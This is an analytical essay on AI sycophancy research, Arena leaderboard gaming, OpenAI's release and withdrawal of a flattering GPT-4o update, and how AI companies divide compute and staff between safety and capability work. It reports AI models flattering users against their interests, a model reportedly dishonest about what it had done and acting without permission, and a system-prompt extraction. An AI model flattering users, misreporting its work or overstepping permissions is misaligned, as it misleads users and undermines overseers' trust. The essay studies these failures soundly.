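Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or their interests, is common in released models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 of them on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models cleared the poster of blame in 51% of cases.

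Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read either a sycophantic answer or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. In the second experiment, those who talked to the sycophantic model were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

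People also choose a sycophantic model after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of the participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

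A company's choice of metric may strongly affect how objective its model becomes. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective AI lower for respect and trust than an ordinary one. But they exchanged about as many messages with it, averaging 3.57 rounds per discussion, compared with 3.38 for the ordinary AI and 3.28 for the most sycophantic. A company that trained its model on ratings like these would make it less objective, while one that counted messages would have little reason to. The discussions were short, so they are weak evidence of whether people would return a month later.

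Obvious flattery can backfire. Some participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) became suspicious of an AI that complimented them and adjusted its opinions to match theirs, and one compared it to a "yes man". When the AI agreed in a neutral tone, people seemed more likely to take it as genuine support for their ideas. Training on users' approval may therefore favor agreement that users don't recognize as flattery. A company would also have more trouble detecting such agreement, because users won't complain about something they haven't noticed.

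These experiments took place outside the companies' own products and measured ratings, choices and stated intentions. They make it plausible that sycophancy raises retention over a week or two, which is as long as most A/B tests last. It may not keep customers paying for a year, especially if they use the model for work and suffer the consequences of bad advice.

### Publishing the best of many scores

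Companies also compete on scores that outsiders publish. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. The press and the industry follow the ranking closely, so a few extra points can be valuable.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested many private variants of a model and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 private models on the site between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

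This raises scores even if all the variants are equally good, because the winner's curse applies to noisy votes as well as to A/B tests. The table shows how far, on average, the best score exceeds the true one. The right-hand column assumes a standard deviation of 10 points, or a 95% uncertainty range of about 20 points either way.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess, in standard deviations of noise | Average excess in points |
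|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, the organization behind the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping uncertainty ranges, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from this noise. LMArena estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes. By the formula behind the table, that implies noise of about 5 points, half the amount assumed in the right-hand column.

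The two sides disagree more about variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in simulations, but they give conflicting figures, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena pointed out that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It also argued that finding the best variant is a legitimate use of the site, because the public then gets a better model. It said its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for.

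Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

A company can also train its model to win Arena votes. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built to resemble the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not hold for human voters.

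Fixed benchmarks become less reliable when their questions and answers end up in a model's training data. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, after finding that leading models could reproduce solutions from memory. Cursor instead built a private benchmark from its own engineers' work. Those tasks are much less likely to be in models' training data, but customers have to trust Cursor's evaluation of its own product.

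### Llama 4 and the rules that followed

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd*, advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which it attributed to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It fell to fifth when Arena adjusted for response length and formatting. The standard version, which anyone could download, later ranked 32nd.

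LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version's answers were longer, had more formatting and often contained emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized for human preference. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions.

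Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had fallen out with the company over its direction, and he may have known this only secondhand, since he had recently said he had almost nothing to do with its language models after the first Llama. *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, The Decoder's summary of the interview, reports him saying that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. If so, gaming the leaderboard did the team far more harm than good.

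By April 2026, Arena had stricter rules that directly addressed what Meta did. If a company wants a score published before the model's release, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the released model.

Scores from private testing also remain preliminary until the released model has collected enough fresh votes. These votes reduce the benefit of luck. If Arena weights old and new votes equally, a score that was 15 points too high by luck will be only about 7.5 points too high once there are as many new votes as old ones. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private variants, suggesting three at a time. Arena still lets companies test multiple variants and withdraw an unreleased model.

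None of these rules stops a company from training a model to suit the voters' tastes, and the operators have defended the practice. They wrote in a 2025 statement, quoted by The Decoder, that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Their argument is reasonable where voters can tell which answer is better. But the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic answers, and those answers made them less willing to repair their quarrels.

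## Why did OpenAI release a flattering model its own testers doubted?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that users had liked but some of its own testers had not. Users complained that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release. This is probably the best-documented release decision at any AI company. OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistake a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

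### How OpenAI approved an update

The update was to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many versions with slightly different training, and the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety went on to an A/B test. OpenAI describes the checks it used at the time:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of prompts for math, coding, chat and personality | Weighed with other evidence |
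| Spot checks by expert staff ("vibe checks") | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and in line with OpenAI's principles | Weighed with other evidence |
| Safety evaluations for misuse | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Could block a release |
| Safety evaluations for misbehavior | Invented facts and deception | Mostly used to track progress |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Weighed with other evidence |

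When a model might be among the most capable yet, OpenAI also checked whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and asked testers inside and outside the company to try to provoke harmful behavior.

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, included an instruction not to flatter users. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

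### How the training produced flattery

In training, OpenAI combines several reward signals, each with its own weight, for things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

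A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.1 points higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the model learns to flatter when

0.3w > 0.1(1 − w)

which means when w is above 25%. The primary signal can therefore lose even if it has nearly three quarters of the weight.

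The example also shows why testing changes separately can miss the problem. Suppose two changes each give 15% of the weight to signals that favor flattery this strongly. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher. With both, those signals carry 30% of the weight, and the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but it says that each change in the update, including those involving memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial when tested alone.

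The system prompt may have contributed too. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the withdrawal. OpenAI supposedly told the model to "match the user's vibe" in the earlier prompt and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" in the later one. OpenAI confirms that it changed the prompt to reduce the flattery, but its account of the causes focuses on training.

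### The decision to release HH

Staff called the most successful version HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters say how large the effect was.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH a vibe check. One member said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

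OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because ignoring a warning about a known danger is a worse mistake for executives than discounting a few colleagues' unease.

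OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back HH, an update with good test results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Complaints started immediately. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

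There are at least two possible explanations for why the public's reaction seems to contradict the A/B test. Fortune reported at the time that Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, guessed it was a "New Coke phenomenon". New Coke was a sweeter recipe that beat the original in Coca-Cola's taste tests in 1985 and then provoked a customer backlash. People may similarly enjoy flattery in a short test and tire of it later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback, which is consistent with Piper's guess.

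The other explanation is that most users did like HH. An A/B test measures an average, which can rise even if a minority hates the change, and the people who complained online may have been that minority. In that case, a longer test might also have favored HH, but OpenAI withdrew the model too soon to find out.

### The replacement was sycophantic too

OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. It told the public that GG gave "more balanced responses", but chief executive Sam Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved the model's math, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

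OpenAI's decision to restore GG is in some ways stronger evidence about its priorities than its decision to release HH. OpenAI could say it had only a vague warning about HH, but it knew that GG flattered people when it decided the improvements in capability were worth keeping anyway. It was also working on fixes and may have expected the problem to be short-lived.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, or how many would have happened with a less flattering version. Several families have sued.

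### Did OpenAI ignore a warning or lack a measurement?

One reading of the HH decision is that commercial incentives overrode a warning. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes this view, describing the update as "optimizing for immediate gratification over potentially harmful outcomes". In early 2023, OpenAI hired an outside company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, said this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success.

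OpenAI says it lacked a way to detect the sycophancy. Its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough, and its A/B tests did not have the right signals. Staff who investigated abuse were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of HH partly supports this explanation, since a company that wanted engagement above all else might have kept the model and waited for the complaints to die down. But the complaints also threatened OpenAI's business, so a company that cared only about revenue might have withdrawn HH too.

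The two readings are compatible, because a company's priorities influence what it measures. OpenAI had tracked returning users for about two years before HH. It could have built a test for sycophancy over the same period, since a researcher had identified the risk in 2021 and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI was working on one in April 2025, but it wasn't ready.

It is therefore unlikely that OpenAI lacked the test because it was unaware of the risk. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and MIT had also surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because people who were already lonely used ChatGPT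 more, but the finding still gave OpenAI a reason not to treat more use as proof of benefit.

The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI had measured the benefit but had only its testers' opinion about the harm, and it gave the measurement more weight. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would predict this. This explanation doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to have knowingly traded users' welfare for growth.

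### From the promise to the Code Orange

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release. It also promised to act on rough measurements or testers' judgment "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, Model Behavior's doubts would have been enough to stop HH.

OpenAI also invested more in A/B testing. In September 2025 it announced that it was buying Statsig, whose software it already used to run experiments. *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications* (Crouse, 2025) gives the price as $1.1 billion in stock, for a company with 150 employees. OpenAI put Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, in charge of engineering for ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex (OpenAI, *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, 2025). His responsibilities included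 "Integrity", the usual name at technology companies for the teams that deal with abuse of their products.

The purchase shows how much OpenAI valued quick experiments, but better testing software can also serve safety. A system that measures how many users return each day can count flattering replies too, if someone decides to track them.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered people much less. In OpenAI's targeted tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%, according to *Egy korszak véget ér* on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. In early data from real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. An October update improved how the model responded to people in distress. OpenAI's accompanying *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced two new sets of tests, for unhealthy emotional dependence and mental health.

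Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set several goals, including increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

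For a product with hundreds of millions of daily users, 5% growth means at least ten million more people a day. If each successful experiment added 0.3%, the average for Airbnb's search team, OpenAI would need more than 16 successes in under three months. New customers would provide some of the growth without any change to the model. Even so, a goal like this pressures product teams to release every small gain they can find.

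The Code Orange is the clearest sign that someone in charge of the product thought OpenAI had lost users because ChatGPT had become less validating. Turley may have been wrong about the cause, because Google's models were also improving. OpenAI let people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "candid", but didn't bring back the old model as the default. Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

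On December 1, Altman went further and declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he moved resources to improving ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including AI agents and advertising. Both of these projects were potential sources of revenue, so this is evidence that improving the chatbot can take resources from other work, but not that it took them from safety. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, Altman also wanted "better use of user signals". User ratings had helped cause the flattery in April, although a company that has learned from the mistake could use them more carefully.

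OpenAI has not said whether it reached the 5% goal, but it missed a related one. It had hoped ChatGPT would have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and The Information reported in late July 2026 that ChatGPT was only then approaching that number.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The release had been planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was less lazy but worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, includes a quote that the model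 "didn't quite meet the bar".

In April 2025, OpenAI had mostly just tracked deception. Now it cancelled a finished model partly because of it, as it had promised. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold this model back, since a customer who lets a model operate a computer will be angry if it lies about what it did. HH would have been a harder test of the promise, because flattery pleases many of the people it harms. There is no public record of OpenAI holding back a model that won its A/B tests because staff thought it was bad for users.

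OpenAI now tests for emotional dependence as part of its release process. *GPT-5.5 Instant*, its safety report on a 2026 model, says that the model did worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also checked conversations during its online experiments and saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. Checking live conversations is an improvement on April 2025, when the A/B tests could not show how sycophantic the model was.

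As with A/B tests, the offline result is more reassuring if the test is large. Suppose a company gives each model 500 randomly chosen prompts, and the old model breaks the rules on 5% of them. The difference would be statistically significant only if the new model broke them on about 8.2% or more, over one and a half times the old rate. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring the model after launch and look into why its offline and online results differed.

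The tests may also measure the wrong thing. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the safety report on a related model, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's mental health measures track only whether a reply broke the company's policy, not "whether the response helps versus harms the user". A reply can follow the policy and still encourage someone to rely on ChatGPT instead of calling a friend.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, despite protests from people who had become attached to it. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o each day, according to Fortune (2026), so the company had little to lose commercially.

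### Did advertising change the metrics?

In January 2026, before it began testing ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI published its ad principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It promised that ads would not influence answers and added, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The principles do not mention daily users or retention, so OpenAI could keep this promise and still pursue a goal like the one in the Code Orange memo. If 5% more people open ChatGPT on a given day and each stays as long as before, OpenAI can show about 5% more ads.

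A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that the promise will be hard to keep and hard to check, because small gains in engagement can be so profitable. It cites Meta, where an 8% rise in engagement in the second quarter of 2025 came with a 22% rise in ad revenue. Much of that revenue increase may have had other causes, since Meta's new ad model was also raising conversions at about that time.

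Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on safety policies and pricing at OpenAI, resigned over the ads in February. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that she had "deep reservations" about OpenAI's strategy but did not object to advertising itself. Hitzig wrote in a New York Times essay that OpenAI already optimized for daily users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic". *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* shows that she was citing press reports, so her essay does not independently confirm them.

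Advertising also can't explain why OpenAI released HH and set the 5% goal, because it did both before it showed any ads. At the time, subscriptions already gave it a reason to want more regular users.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected "consumer trust metrics", which it didn't define, and that few people dismissed the ads. According to Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*, OpenAI says it puts user trust first, followed by value to users, value to advertisers and then revenue. These statements don't show whether product teams now have different targets.

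OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company also monitors return visits, because people come back to a chatbot they find useful. That is often true, but someone who depends on ChatGPT for reassurance also comes back every day. To tell usefulness from dependence, OpenAI would have to measure how its users are doing as well as how often they return.

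### Safety budgets and release decisions

We can infer very little from the HH decision about how much OpenAI spends on safety. A test for sycophancy probably costs almost nothing compared with training a model, so its absence in April 2025 suggests a lack of attention rather than money. Even with twice as many safety researchers, OpenAI could still have released HH if none of them had the authority to stop it.

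HH is also famous because it went wrong in public. If testers' doubts had stopped an earlier update, hardly anyone outside OpenAI would know, and one failure can't show how often such doubts stop a release.

OpenAI's files may contain some of the missing evidence. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed its records on sycophancy, advertising and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). These records might show how much HH increased users' daily returns and whether retention goals affected later releases. Investigators would need to see the staff and computing power that safety teams requested and received to find out whether pursuing those goals also took resources from safety work.

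## What share of AI firms' resources goes to safety?

Anthropic estimates that it put about 6% of its research computing power into safety work during one week of July 2026. This seems to be the only recent such figure from a leading AI company. For the others, outsiders have only an old promise, news of staff departures and publication counts. Even full access to the companies' accounts would not settle the question, because people disagree about which work counts as safety.

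### Which work counts as safety?

Some work makes a model both safer and more useful. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers began partly as alignment research, and companies now rely on it to make their products helpful. Teaching a programming agent to ask before it deletes files protects customers and makes the agent easier to sell.

Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power for research. Pure capability work takes 80, pure safety work takes 5, and the other 15 go to projects that serve both purposes. The company could truthfully report safety's share as 5% if it counts only the pure safety work, 20% if it counts everything that helps safety, or 12.5% if it splits the mixed projects evenly.

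Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use the strictest rule, classifying any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also makes the model safer. They want outsiders to be able to check whether a company has slowed down, and a looser rule would let it hide capability research under a safety label. The same rule is a poor measure of safety investment because it excludes mixed projects. A company that wants to look responsible will tend to count all of them as safety work.

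The answer also depends on what the share is a share of. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an invented company that divides its computing power like this:

| Use | Share of all computing power |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers whose conversations feed into training | 2% |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% |
| Filters that look for misuse | 4% |
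| Idle chips | 7% |

If all the research with little effect on capability is safety research, safety gets 6% of research (4 out of 68) and 4% of the total. Adding the misuse filters brings safety's share of the total to 8%.

Safety's share of staff can differ from its share of computing power, because safety researchers may need fewer chips than their colleagues. If they make up 15% of a research staff and each uses a third as much computing power as each of their colleagues, safety accounts for 5.6% of the computing power. Neither figure includes the revenue a company loses by delaying a release for safety reasons.

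### How much AI companies spend in total

The research group Epoch AI has broken down the spending of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, come from the detailed accounts they published when they listed their shares in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections near the end of the year, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

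| Company and period | Total expenses | Computing for research | Computing for customers | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30%, including other costs | (under staff) |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

The breakdown has no category for safety spending, which is spread across several of these columns. A safety researcher's salary counts as a staff cost, and the researcher's experiments count as research computing. The cost of running a filter that checks customers' requests while the model answers them probably falls under computing for customers.

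Most research computing goes to experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that about 10% of this went to the final training of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic training data, basic research and models it never released. The share for final training was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

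This affects whether capability work can crowd out safety work. A company can't easily take chips from a final training run halfway through, but it can reassign an experiment's chips from one week to the next. A safety team that wants more computing power therefore competes mostly with other people's experiments, any of which might produce the next small gain.

Anthropic's computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $11.6 billion, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic also told investors that the market for computing power is "intensely competitive" and that failing to secure enough of it is a significant risk. Money is much less scarce for the company than computing power. According to Mowshowitz, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

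Accounting rules don't require a company to report safety spending separately, even in a prospectus, which could otherwise be a good place to look for it because misleading investors is illegal. Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from Anthropic's prospectus include no figure for safety spending. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the document to play down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. That would make sense, because investors may see safety as reducing profits, whereas regulators and the public would probably like to see high spending.

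Anthropic also has to report on the public good it does, because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with those of the people it affects. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company's disclosures about that good describe effort instead of results, and proposes a second public document on the costs to everyone else. Safety's share of spending would also measure effort, since a company could double it and get nothing useful for the money.

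### What Anthropic's 6% includes

The 6% estimate appeared alongside a proposal in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic said it chose the last measure because computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

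EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took an estimated 6% of research computing from July 13 to 20, while research that AI systems drove themselves took about 12%. The two categories may overlap, since AI agents can also run safety experiments.

According to Epoch AI, research made up about 60% of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025. If that share was the same in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion on research computing that quarter. The 6% would then be about $200 million, which is a lot of money for safety research but less than 2% of the quarter's revenue. This rough estimate leaves out salaries and assumes that the week in July was typical of the months before it.

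One week can easily be unusual. Suppose a company normally uses 100 units a week for research, 8 of them for safety. If it starts a large training run that adds 33 units, safety's share drops from 8% to 6% even though the safety teams' work hasn't changed. In a week with less other research than usual, the share would be misleadingly high.

Anthropic added that it would expect its numbers to change if companies agreed to slow down together, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just urged them to. This comes close to admitting that competition affects how the company divides its resources, as the race models predict. But the remark covers all three measures, and Anthropic didn't say which way safety's share would move.

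In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training of frontier models and said that new safety monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because it is measured against the monitored work rather than all of OpenAI's computing, and the monitoring may not include any research. If 100 units of work need another 20 for monitoring, monitoring takes 17% of the combined amount. If OpenAI monitored only half of its computing this way, monitoring would take about 9% of the total. The figure suggests that a company can quickly find a large amount of computing power for safety when it decides it has to.

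### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than all of humanity. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, both of its leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the work of the safety team that was promised this share. They agreed that the team never received anything close to 20%. Its quarterly allocation was far below that, and OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly reviews. One source said the shortage stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, though it did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one.

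The sources spoke anonymously, partly because OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the shares of former employees who criticized it. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, publicly confirmed the main point. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

It is harder to determine whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined the promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest at the end. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units a year and the company now has 1,000. Reserving 20 units a year would take 2% of today's total, and reserving 5 would take 0.5%, which is probably much less than most people imagined when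 they heard "20%".

In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI maintained that it was keeping its 20% promise and had always meant it to cover safety work across the company. The original announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI called the new team its main bet but said it expected many other teams to contribute. But the announcement was about aligning superintelligent systems, while the letter referred to "AI safety", a broader category that could include spam filters and so makes 20% easier to reach. On the most generous reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet the promise.

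The Superalignment case is the best evidence that a safety team at a leading company asked for chips and didn't get them. It fits the prediction that a fast-growing company will run short of chips for safety before it runs short of money. It is weaker evidence about why the team didn't get the chips. Leike blamed products, but Kahn doesn't report which projects got the chips instead, or how often OpenAI turned down requests from other teams.

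Office politics may explain part of the shortage. Five of the sources said it got worse after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman, and Altman was reinstated. Sutskever never returned to work, and nobody left on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage went back to the team's beginning. If influence decides who gets chips, a safety team might get too few even when small product improvements earn little.

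### How many people work on safety?

Public staff counts are even less complete than figures on computing power. The Superalignment team had about 25 members when OpenAI closed it. Fortune (2024) reported that eight more OpenAI researchers, including cofounder John Schulman, left in the months around the two leaders' resignations. Departures alone don't show what share of AI firms' staff works on safety, because OpenAI may have hired replacements, and anyone who joins a rival's safety team adds to the count there.

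Reorganizations make the numbers even harder to interpret. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organization. The team's official headcount fell from 25 to zero. Some of the researchers may have continued the same work, closer to the people who build the models, while others may have moved to capability research, and an organization chart would not show which.

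The kind of safety work can change too. After Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. A company that moved 25 people from theory to testing would report the same number of safety staff but have less protection against the dangers that Superalignment had been set up to study.

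### What the companies publish

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke tried to measure the share from published research. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. An AI model, Gemini Flash 3, estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a piece as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one, and then fitted a trend for each company.

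Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic. Finke calls the downward trend "very robust". It was a surprise, because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. Finke suggests that this reputation dates mostly from around 2023.

A commenter soon pointed out that Finke's Anthropic result was based only on posts from the company's main site, although Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate one. Suppose a company publishes ten safety pieces and ten others every year. If it moves five of the safety pieces to another site, their share on the main site falls from 50% to 33%, although its research hasn't changed. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a second version.

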